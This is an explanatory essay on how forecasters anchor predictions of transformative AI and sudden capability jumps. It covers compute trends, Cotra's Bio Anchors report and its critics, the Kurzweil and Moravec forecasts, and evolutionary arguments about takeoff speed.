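# How to anchor forecasts of sudden gains in AI capability

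## What is being predicted, and what an anchor is

Forecasters of transformative AI try to predict when artificial intelligence will change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, for example by automating most scientific research. Some also try to predict whether AI will get there along the present trend, on a steeper one, or in a sudden jump. There are no past cases to count, so a forecaster has to start from something familiar, called an anchor, and reason outward. The anchor may be the human brain, evolution, the history of other technologies, an imagined course of events, or the measured progress of AI itself. Forecasters have arrived at dates decades apart, partly because they were not all predicting the same event.

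### Three milestones

The phrase "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation since renamed. Holden Karnofsky, in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016), used it to mean AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Most people take the phrase to mean something much smaller. Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* (2019), attributed this partly to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", and charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history to show how large a change the phrase is meant to describe. On those charts, the change after the industrial revolution is much larger than any change around the Black Death or the two world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019)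 applies the same standard and places the reshaping of business, and even mass surveillance, far below it.

Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* later defined the term by an ability instead of an effect, as AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. An ability can exist for some time before it affects the economy, so the two definitions could call for different forecast dates.

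The other two milestones are narrower and concern work inside AI companies. Both come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. An Automated Coder is an AI good enough at coding that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives the exact definition. If a present-day AI project lost all its human coders, an Automated Coder using 5% of the project's computing supply could keep the work going as fast as human coders would without any AI. It therefore need not outperform the mixed teams of humans and AI that companies actually employ.

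A Superhuman AI Researcher must do all that and also have research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The standard is a staff of human researchers who are all as good as the project's best one. A company with such an AI would prefer automated researchers alone to a team of the best humans without AI.

You can't infer much about the date of one milestone from a forecast of another unless you also forecast the gap between them. AI may automate coding well before it can replace human research taste, and automating all the coding at one company doesn't mean automating biology. In simulations using the settings of Eli Lifland, one of its builders, the AI Futures Project's model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence (roughly, AI far beyond the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) would arrive less than a year after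 the Automated Coder, and a 43% chance that it would arrive less than three years after. Forecasters call the period before full automation of AI research "timelines" and the period after it "takeoff". *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, covers only timelines because its model treats coding and research taste as a single skill.

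A question's wording alone can also change the forecast date. In a 2023 survey of AI academics that the AI Futures Project cites, the median date was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task, and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. A median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. If machines could outperform humans at every task, it's hard to see why it would take another 69 years for all occupations to become automatable, so much of the gap must come from how people read the questions.

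### Computation and what it buys

A modern AI system acquires its abilities through training, a process that repeatedly has a neural network make a guess, compares the guess with the right answer or a score, and slightly shifts the network's internal numbers. Training computation is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second would perform about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days. The usual figure for hardware and brains is a rate, FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with this total. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training computation for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year.

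Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. To estimate it, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on one capability scale. They then assumed that capability C depends on training computation F as C = k log F + b, where k is the return to more computation and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). With their values of 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, the factor is about 6. But k varied a lot between the three families of models they could use, and the plausible range ran from no gain to fiftyfold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. Some of the spread may be real variation with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes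 experiments in which all the innovations tested saved a combined factor of about 8 at 10^15 FLOP. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, a single change, from an older network design called the LSTM to the transformer behind today's language models, saved a factor of 352. If that is right, a yearly rate of algorithmic progress is hard to interpret without knowing the scale it applies to.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency. A laboratory that uses four times last year's computation, with methods that need only a third as much, has twelve times the effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates annual growth for the whole field by multiplying three factors: 1.5 for computation per dollar, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25, which the paper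 rounds down to tenfold a year.

Effective compute depends on a measure of capability, since without one we can't say that a new method reaches "the same" capability with less computation. The AI Futures Project pointed this out in August 2026, and its forecasters also doubted that a single number for training computation still determines how capable a model is. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses "effective compute" differently, for the amount of research labour that AI systems supply when they run, which is unrelated to the size of a training run. Here the term always has Epoch's meaning.

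Two measures of capability come up often. METR's time horizon is the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. (The "effective horizon length" in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors, is a different measure, of how much experience a model needs before it is clear whether a change to it helped.) Uplift is the factor by which AI help speeds up a kind of work, so an uplift of 2x in coding means coding twice as fast.

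### How to measure a jump

A capability jump is a gain well above the earlier trend. It is most naturally measured in the years of progress at the old rate that would have produced the same gain. AI Impacts, a research group, has used this measure to compare unrelated technologies. The group's *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of computer chess, where an advance in 2007 equaled a bit over five years of progress at the earlier rate.

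For anything that grows exponentially the sum is short:

years early = log₂(observed value ÷ trend value) × doubling time in years

A large multiple over the trend line can be a modest jump when the measure grows quickly. If a measure doubles every four months and a new model scores 8 times the trend line's value for its release date, the model is three doublings ahead, or one year early. If the measure doubled every seven months, the same score would put the model 21 months early.

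AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* uses the label "moderate discontinuity" for 10 to 100 years of progress in one step, and "large" for 100 or more. Those thresholds suit ships and explosives better than AI. On a measure that doubles every four months, ten years is thirty doublings, a factor of about a billion. A system expected to have a time horizon of one hour would need one of more than 100,000 years to count as a moderate discontinuity. An AI advance could therefore fall far short of "moderate" and still upset plans that depended on the trend. Stating the size in months or years of progress is better than using these labels.

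A jump in level also differs from a lasting change in slope. After a jump, progress resumes at the old rate, so if one model arrives a year early, its successors do too. A change in slope may involve no jump, but the lead over the old trend keeps growing. Both can happen together, as they did around the invention of the printing press. AI Impacts (2015) found sudden jumps in the number of books produced around that time, and soon afterwards the doubling time fell from 104 years to 43.

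With AI the two are easy to mix up. Ho and colleagues found that capability at the frontier rose by 0.352 units a year on their scale before April 2024 and by 0.689 afterwards. One year past the break, then, the best models stood 0.337 units above the old line, which is almost exactly one year of progress at the old rate. Anyone who checked only on that date would have reported a one-year jump. Two years past the break, if the new slope held, the lead would be nearly two years. (The break itself is not beyond doubt. When the researchers ran their method on simulated data with no acceleration in it, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time.)

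For long-range forecasts, the slope of the trend can matter more than any single jump. The AI Futures Project's model allows each doubling of the time horizon to be easier than the one before, and METR noted that changing this setting could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

Sudden progress is also different from fast progress. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes Paul Christiano, who expects AI that makes the economy grow by 50% to come before AI that doubles it, probably by some years. Such progress would be continuous but faster than any in economic history.

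### Anchors, and two ways of using them

The term "anchor" comes from the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's 2022 essay series *More Is Different for AI*. It means a reference class, a set of cases similar enough to future AI systems that one can reason from them. Steinhardt named three. Current machine learning is the obvious one, but it doesn't account for emergence, the qualitative changes in what a system can do that come from increasing its scale. The second is humans. A forecaster looks for things people do well and AI does badly, and expects AI to acquire them. The third, the ideal optimizer, is a thought experiment about what a perfect pursuer of some goal would do, and it leaves out most of what researchers know about real neural networks. Steinhardt also put numerical weights on anchors, and wanted anchors mainly to predict what future systems would be like. An anchor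 can be good for that but poor for predicting when such systems will come, or the reverse. The human anchor, for instance, suggests which abilities to expect but not how quickly they will appear.

A forecaster picks an anchor deliberately and can defend the choice. This differs from the anchoring bias of psychology, in which people's estimates tend to drift toward whatever number they saw first, even an irrelevant one. Forecasters are still at risk of this bias, because someone who starts from a published date of 2050 may adjust too little when the evidence changes.

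Forecasters can use an anchor in either of two styles of reasoning. With the outside view, they place the case in a reference class of similar cases and look at how often those turned out a certain way. With the inside view, they reason from the particular parts and causes of the case at hand. The two can lead to different conclusions about the same trend. In late 2025 the AI Futures Project put the revenue of frontier AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing roughly fourfold annually. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. A forecaster taking the outside view would object that every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off, while one taking the inside view could reply that AI could in principle do every kind of work, so the usual ceiling may not apply.

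The outside view is hard to apply to AI because the forecaster must choose a reference class, and AI may be one more technology or something closer to a new kind of worker. Errors in an inside view are harder to notice. The group's previous model assumed that software research never gets harder, and its builders hadn't realized this. Correcting that assumption and lowering the estimates of how much early AI systems help made the predicted date for a coding milestone about two years later.

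There are four positions in the debate. Forecasters who start from the brain estimate how much computation it performs and ask when someone could afford to train an AI on that scale. Those who argue by analogy look at how evolution, earlier technologies and other complex systems changed, and how often they changed suddenly. Scenario writers and thought experimenters make assumptions about future AI and work out, step by step, what would follow. Those who trust measured trends extrapolate quantities such as time horizon, uplift or revenue.

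### What a fair test requires

We can check these forecasts against events only if they have a date, a stated probability and a claim that observers can settle. Many well-known forecasts lack at least one. Muehlhauser repeated Open Philanthropy's view that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, which has a date and a probability. But according to a footnote, the impact need not have happened by then and might only be more or less locked in, which observers in 2036 won't be able to verify. The forecast also wouldn't be refuted if nothing transformative had happened by 2036, because events with a 10% chance usually don't happen. Testing the probability would take many such forecasts from the same person or method, to see whether events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten.

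The Automated Coder is more sharply defined but hard to test directly, because no company is likely to dismiss its engineers just to find out whether the AI could manage alone. Observers will have to infer the answer from uplift and similar evidence. Judging a forecast also requires knowing its conditions. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's dates have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a missed date would not show that the forecasters were wrong if governments had slowed development.

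Forecasts also change. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028 in the three months before the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Forecasters should revise their forecasts on new evidence, but each version has to be scored as published.

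## The brain as a measure of the computation needed

The human brain is an obvious anchor because it can do everything that transformative AI would have to do, and nothing else we know of can. If you estimate how much computation a brain performs and how quickly computers are getting cheaper, you can work out when a machine of the same power will be affordable. Early forecasters based this calculation on the cost of running such a machine. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Bio Anchors), used the cost of training one, which is far higher, and arrived at a date around 2050. That date now looks much too late, mostly because of a number unrelated to the brain.

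### Forecasts from hardware alone

The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in the 1988 book *Mind Children* that strong AI, a machine with the general abilities of a person, would arrive around 2010. Moravec began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue in the eye, whose work seemed simple enough for a program to imitate. If the retina only detects edges and motion, a computer can match it with about 10^9 calculations per second. Multiplying this by the brain's size relative to the retina gives an estimate for the whole brain. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, found that this ratio ranges from a thousand to a million, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. The brain would then perform between 10^12 and 10^15 calculations per second. Moravec settled on 10^13, which the fastest computers seemed likely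 to reach by about 2010.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the same kind of forecast with a higher figure for the brain. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he estimated that the brain performs about 10^16 calculations per second by scaling up from computer models of particular regions, such as those that process sound. He forecast human-level AI for 2029.

A computer as powerful as the brain is useless without the right software, as both Moravec and Kurzweil knew. Moravec argued that computing power was what held AI back, and Kurzweil devoted a chapter to the software problem. In machine learning, training produces the software, so we can measure the difficulty by how much computation training takes. The image classifier ResNet-152 needs about 10^10 operations to classify one picture. Training it took about 10^19 operations, a billion times more, according to Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much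 Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* A forecast that counts only the computation needed to run a system therefore leaves out nearly all of the computation required.

By 2020, a graphics chip costing about $10,000 could perform up to 10^14 operations per second, ten times Moravec's figure for the brain, but strong AI did not yet exist.

### Counting the brain's operations

Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and estimated in several ways how many FLOP per second would be enough to do what the brain does. The method that got the most weight starts from the brain's roughly 10^11 neurons and the 10^14 to 10^15 connections between them, called synapses. A neuron sends out an electrical pulse, or spike, once every one to ten seconds. Multiplying the number of synapses by this rate gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses each second.

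A simple model of what one arriving spike does to the next neuron takes about 1 FLOP. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated, which gives a total of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second for the whole brain. Models of whether a neuron fires take between 100 and a million FLOP per second per neuron, which gives the same range across 10^11 neurons. Learning probably fits within that range too, since many of the processes involved are slow. The brain has other ways of signalling, including other types of cells and chemicals, but most are slower or less precise than spikes, and Carlsmith guessed that they would not add much to the total.

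Cross-checks gave a wider range. Neural networks that predict how the retina's cells fire use far more computation than Moravec estimated, and scaling them up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP per second. But those networks may use more computation than necessary, and the retina is more specialised than the rest of the brain. Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

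These estimates are of how much computation would be enough, and less might do. Carlsmith compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If it has 100,000, that many are enough to build another, but a better engineer might need far fewer. The range from 10^13 to 10^17 is also wide for forecasting purposes. If the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, those four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) amount to 33 years of hardware progress.

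### From running a brain to training one

Cotra built on Carlsmith's work. Her question was how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. She took 10^15 FLOP per second as the brain's rate and assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, because human designs tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. For most of her estimates she then used this formula:

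training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. A language model reads three or four words in a subjective second. P is the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. K and α come from experiments on how the amount of data needed grows with model size. H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model helped.

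In one example of the formula, Cotra estimates the compute needed to train a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. People need hours to learn a game, so H is about one hour, or 3,600 seconds. She guessed that the model should be bigger than a bee's brain and smaller than a mouse's, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, it would need about 6.5 × 10^10 horizons of experience. Multiplying that by H and by the FLOP per subjective second gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost around $200 million in 2020. Cotra was not surprised that no one had spent that much on training a model to play video games.

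Effective horizon length was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. When a model is trained to predict the next word, each prediction can be checked almost immediately. Some abilities may take much longer to judge. People learn new skills from far less data than neural networks need, and Cotra suspected that evolution had selected for this over many generations. If so, telling which of two similar models learns better might take months or years of subjective experience.

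Developers might find shortcuts, though. Human raters can reward behaviour that will be useful later, much as parents praise a child for doing homework. Developers can also train a model on short steps of reasoning, then chain those steps to make decisions that take longer. OpenAI's system for the game Dota 2 played matches of about 20 minutes but used a horizon of about two minutes. Cotra therefore split the range into short horizons (up to about 17 minutes), medium ones (up to about 12 days) and long ones (up to about 32 years).

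Each anchor in the table below is one of her six hypotheses about the right comparison, and its weight is the probability she gave it.

| Anchor | How Cotra estimated it | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A model somewhat larger than the brain, with feedback in seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
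| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with feedback over years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same size of model, with feedback in hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same size of model, with feedback over months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
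| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | no estimate | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds performs 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, partly because existing models learned much less efficiently than people. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, was trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text and still couldn't do most jobs that involve language. She also reasoned that if training runs as small as those of 2019 could produce transformative AI, some company would already have done it. Ruling out runs that small and giving less probability to slightly larger ones raised the median to 10^28 FLOP.

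For the evolution anchor, she multiplied about 10^16 seconds of evolution by 10^21 creatures alive at a time, each performing 10^4 FLOP per second. The typical creature is a nematode, a tiny worm. Nematodes are so numerous that, by her figures, their nervous systems together perform about as much computation as all human brains.

The genome anchor rests on the fact that evolution searched through compact genomes of about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes, rather than through all possible brains. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact. If that were easy, training the video game player would have cost only a few million dollars, and someone would probably have built it.

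She started with the long-horizon anchor, which makes the fewest optimistic assumptions, and put an 80% chance on that much computation or less being enough. She gave the medium-horizon anchor the most weight because she thought the shortcuts would probably help, but perhaps not enough to bring the horizon down to minutes.

Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, counts five anchors and gives 10^45 FLOP for evolution, but the Bio Anchors report has six anchors and gives 10^41 FLOP for evolution.

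### When someone could afford it

The other half of the forecast concerns money and efficiency. Rose Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* sets out Cotra's assumptions. The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. Spending would then double every two years until about 2040, when a company might pay $100 billion for the computation in a single run. After that, spending would grow more slowly and never exceed 1% of the largest economy's output, roughly what the United States spent on the Manhattan and Apollo projects. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

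Combining these gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100, according to Epoch AI's summary. Cotra rounded her median to 2050. She thought the model probably overstated the chances in the near term, because something other than computation might limit progress. She thought it understated them for later decades, because by then researchers would probably have found better approaches than scaling up the methods of 2020. If even the evolution anchor was too low, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

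### Objections to the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and prominent critic of the report, rejected the approach entirely. He argued that brains and computers work differently, so you can't infer how much computation one needs from how much the other uses. As an analogy, he pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast the arrival of AI from the year when computers could first draw that much power.

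Evidence from AI itself, separate from the comparison with brains, also gives us reason to care about computation. Without it, I think this objection would be decisive. Epoch AI notes that researchers proposed many of deep learning's successful methods decades before they became competitive, which happened only once there was enough computation to run them. There is no similar evidence for power consumption in watts. The objection still casts doubt on the particular figures, since a system that learns differently from the brain could need much more or much less computation than any anchor suggests.

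Yudkowsky also doubted that more computation can make up for missing knowledge. If algorithms double in efficiency about every three years, ten years of progress are worth a factor of about 8 to 16. Someone using the methods of 2006 could then have matched AlphaGo, which beat a top professional at the board game Go in 2016, by using 8 to 16 times as much computation. But *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's earlier review of the dispute, recounts that researchers in 2006 were only starting to publish ways of training deep networks at all. An average rate of algorithmic progress can obscure when an advance depends on a new idea that no amount of hardware will replace.

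This is a good argument against running the formula backwards from 2016, but it works against Cotra only if the methods of 2020 also lacked something essential. She put a 90% chance on those methods being enough with no more computation than the evolution anchor. If they did lack something, her date would be too early, whereas Yudkowsky thought it was too late. He argued that if the existing approach was going to take until 2050, researchers would find a new one well before then. He was right to expect AI sooner, but apparently for the wrong reason, since in Alexander's judgement no such replacement had appeared by early 2026 and most progress had come from scaling.

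Yudkowsky considered the method's record poor, since the date Moravec had forecast for strong AI passed without it. But Moravec left out the computation needed for training, which Cotra included, so his miss is only weak evidence against her version. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky made a related complaint that most of Yudkowsky's critique targeted assumptions Cotra's report explicitly did not make, including one about how closely its estimates of computation should determine anyone's overall forecast.

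The blogger Nostalgebraist made a different criticism, that despite its detail about brains and worms, Cotra's result depended mainly on the assumption that computation would keep getting cheaper. If it does so for long enough, someone will eventually be able to afford any amount of it, including enough to rerun evolution. Nostalgebraist also noted that Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress on very little evidence, as she herself had acknowledged. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* similarly says that she spent most of her time on the anchors and relatively little on prices, algorithms and spending.

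The date that Cotra's model gives for transformative AI depends heavily on its neglected assumptions about hardware prices, spending and algorithms. In 2022 a forecasting tournament asked superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions, about all three. Hadshar put their median answers into the model and left Cotra's anchors unchanged. The median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. The biggest cause was spending on the largest training run, which the superforecasters expected to double every 8.4 years, compared with 2.5 years in Cotra's long-run figure. They also expected the most expensive run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but at least one run had already cost more than that by 2023.

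By comparison, the strange anchors have little effect on the forecast, because the very high and very low ones roughly cancel out. Alexander reports that dropping every anchor except the medium-horizon one barely changes the forecast. He thought Nostalgebraist was wrong about hardware prices but right that one or two parameters could determine the result.

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky conceded most of the weaknesses and defended the method for the more modest purpose of setting bounds. Training one giant model is a brute-force way to get transformative AI. If that will probably become affordable this century, then transformative AI will probably arrive this century, whether by that route or a cleverer one found sooner. Bio Anchors has held up well as a reason not to dismiss this idea, but it did much worse as a limit on how soon transformative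 AI might come. According to Alexander, Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

### The forecast against events

The inputs can now be checked against six years of data. Alexander relies on a comparison by John Crox, who in 2025 reviewed a descendant of Bio Anchors by the researcher Tom Davidson, which adds the effect of AI speeding up AI research. Crox compared the assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements. Training computation had grown 3.6x a year through higher spending, cheaper hardware and longer training runs. Algorithms had improved by 3.0x a year, so effective compute grew by about 10.7x a year.

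Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about spending and hardware prices, but they ignored the growing length of training runs. Their large error was about algorithmic progress, which they assumed to be about 1.3x a year.

Cotra's main source for that number was a 2020 study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They trained six leading models released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had used, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at something nobody has built.

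Her caution explains only part of the error. The study's figure, a halving every 16 months, is about 1.7x a year, so her estimate would have been too low even if she had used it unchanged. Alexander argues that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while many remained at the frontier. The 3x figure is also uncertain, because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely.

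Alexander's figure for the total growth Cotra expected, 3.6x a year, can't describe her whole forecast. It happens to match Epoch's figure for training computation alone. If spending doubles every 2 to 2.5 years, prices halve every 2.5 years and computation requirements halve every 2 to 3.5 years, effective compute grows by 2.1x to 2.6x a year. Davidson's original settings come to about 2.5x. A rate of 3.6x may fit the early 2020s, when Cotra expected spending to climb quickly to $1 billion, but not the decades after 2025.

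The difference is easy to see over the 12 orders of magnitude that Alexander says AI had to cross. The number of years is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor:

- At 2.3x a year, it takes about 33 years, which from 2020 leads to 2053.
- At 3.6x, it takes about 22 years, which leads to 2042.
- At 10.7x, it takes about 12 years, which leads to 2032.

The slowest of these rates gives almost exactly Cotra's median of 2052, which is another sign that 3.6x is higher than the growth she assumed. The same calculation gives a date for each anchor. The table starts from the 10^23 FLOP that Alexander gives for GPT-3 and holds growth constant, which makes the later dates too early because spending can't keep multiplying for decades.

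| Anchor | Reached at 2.3x a year | Reached at 10.7x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2034 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2042 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2049 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2052 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2061 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2070 | 2037 |

At the measured rate, the best models of late 2026 should be past the median of the lifetime anchor and a year or two short of the median of the short-horizon anchor. AI has not yet automated most scientific research, which is some evidence against the lifetime anchor but doesn't refute it, because half of that anchor's probability lies above its median. Between 2028 and 2035, models should reach the anchors that carry most of the weight. Faster growth has narrowed the disagreement from more than 35 years to about 12, so a mistake about the brain now changes a forecast much less.

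Alexander also reports that Davidson's model, rerun with Epoch's numbers, predicts artificial general intelligence in 2030. This slightly oversimplifies the result, because the rerun changed two things. Faster growth alone moved the date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from cutting the training requirement from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, based on an estimate that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. That cut rests on a shaky judgement about how useful AI already was, not on brain comparisons or measured growth rates.

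Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 by August 2022, well before most of this data existed. At about that time, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. He objected that the model used single values for its most important rates instead of ranges. A range for algorithmic progress would have put more probability on early dates, even with the same best guess.

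AI systems can now complete tasks that take people hours, as METR's time horizons show, but this doesn't rule out the anchor with a horizon of seconds, contrary to Alexander's conclusion. METR's horizons describe what a finished model can do, whereas Cotra's describe how it is trained. A model could get nearly all its training from quick feedback, such as predicting the next word, and still do a day's work by chaining short steps together. Cotra listed this possibility in 2020 as a reason short horizons might be enough. If anything, long tasks done by models that learned mostly from quick feedback would be evidence for the short-horizon anchor. To settle whether the anchor holds, we would need to know how much of current models' training depends on feedback that takes hours to arrive.

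### Was Kurzweil right, or lucky?

Many forecasts are now closer to Kurzweil's date of 2029 than to Cotra's 2050, though his is much older and comes from a much cruder calculation. Alexander describes current opinion as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s. It's too early to say whether Kurzweil was right, but his date looks far more plausible than it did in 2020.

I don't think the credit belongs to the method. Moravec used essentially the same one and got 2010, mainly because his estimate of the brain's computation was a thousand times lower. Carlsmith's best guess lies between the two estimates. Anyone who combined it with 2020 hardware prices would have found that ten chips, costing about $100,000, already matched a brain, and would have had to predict human-level AI immediately.

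Kurzweil's calculation also left out the fact that training a system takes vastly more computation than running it, which should have made the date later. It didn't account for companies' willingness to spend enormous sums on a single system or for the rapid improvement of algorithms, both of which should have made the date earlier. These errors seem to have roughly cancelled out, though nothing in the calculation guaranteed that. Kurzweil also expected the software to come largely from reverse-engineering the brain, but the systems that now make 2029 look plausible learned from huge amounts of text and practice.

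Kurzweil deserves credit for predicting that computing power would keep growing exponentially and that AI would follow from it. Cotra predicted the same, and both were right. An advantage of Cotra's model is that we can find its mistakes. When its date looked wrong, people could check the inputs one at a time and see that the one for algorithmic progress was the main source of the error. If AI matches people in 2029, we still won't know which part of Kurzweil's calculation made his forecast correct.

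## Evolution, earlier technologies and complex systems as analogies

Forecasters can use estimates of the brain's computation to judge when a powerful AI might become affordable, but not whether its abilities will arrive gradually or all at once. For that, they often look at how other things have changed. Human evolution seems to contain one enormous jump. Technology has mostly progressed steadily, with a few jumps, and even the most important inventions took decades to change the economy. Many systems in physics and biology behave differently once they are big enough.

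### From apes to humans

Cotra used evolution to estimate an amount of computation, while Eliezer Yudkowsky uses it to argue that AI could suddenly become far more powerful. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* summarises the argument. Our ape-like ancestors were no more capable than chimpanzees. In a geologically short time, their descendants developed language, art and science and came to dominate the world. The change in the brain looks modest by comparison, since a human brain has only about three times as many synapses as a chimpanzee's. If small improvements to a brain can bring such a gain in power, small improvements to an AI might do the same, and its developers might not expect it.

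Tripling the size of an AI model takes about nine times as much computation, because developers usually increase the training data in proportion. With training computation growing fivefold a year, they could do this in about 16 months. So if AI has a jump in capability like the one from chimpanzees to humans, the leading companies could reach it just by staying on the present trend.

In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that one project's AI might improve itself so quickly that it would leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson also expected AI to speed up economic growth enormously, but he thought the gains would be spread across many firms and countries, as they were after earlier accelerations such as the industrial revolution. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that part of Hanson's position has aged badly. Hanson had expected the first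 AIs of human ability to be uploads, copies of human brains running on computers, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. His point about shared gains doesn't depend on uploads, though.

Paul Christiano took over the gradualist side of the debate in 2018. To make the disagreement testable, he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. AI Impacts searched history for the opposite pattern, a doubling without an earlier doubling over a period four times as long. It found this only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, probably, at some time between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Estimates of world output that long ago are little better than guesses, so these are weak precedents for a fast takeoff. Even the industrial revolution was gradual enough to count as slow.

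Christiano replies to the evolutionary argument that natural selection had hardly selected chimpanzees for inventing technology, doing science or learning from accumulated culture, because their survival depends very little on these abilities. Simple changes may therefore have been available that would have improved the abilities greatly, and our ancestors gained them quickly once selection favoured them. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness all the time and adopt simple improvements as soon as they find them, so a large stock of unused ones shouldn't build up.

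*Continuing the takeoffs debate* splits this into two claims. One is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for cultural ability all along. The other is that AI developers will keep selecting for whatever makes their systems more capable.

The second claim is the weaker one. Everyone can agree that simple changes to apes made a huge difference, because humans did evolve. It is less clear whether developers would overlook similar changes to AI. Evolution always selected for one broad goal, reproductive success, but still took a very long time to reach changes that served that goal extremely well. Developers also have a broad goal, but they can only select for what they can measure, mainly test scores and sales. An ability that no one measures could lag for years and then improve suddenly once someone works on it.

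If Christiano is right, an AI at the "chimpanzee" stage should already be quite valuable, even though real chimpanzees can't do office work. The evidence so far is mixed. By late 2025, AI companies were earning billions from systems that could not replace most workers, so AI did become useful well before it matched people. But their revenue was only about 0.02% of the world economy, so a steep rise could still come later.

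Quintin Pope raises what I think is a better objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. A "sharp left turn" is a point at which an AI's abilities start growing much faster than training had been adding them. Pope argues that something like this happened to humans because each brain had to learn from scratch, and almost everything it learned was lost when it died. Once people began passing on knowledge through language and culture, each generation could build on the last, and human abilities grew much faster. AI training doesn't throw away its progress like this, and language models learn from humanity's accumulated writing from the start. So the biggest cause of the human jump may already have had its effect on AI.

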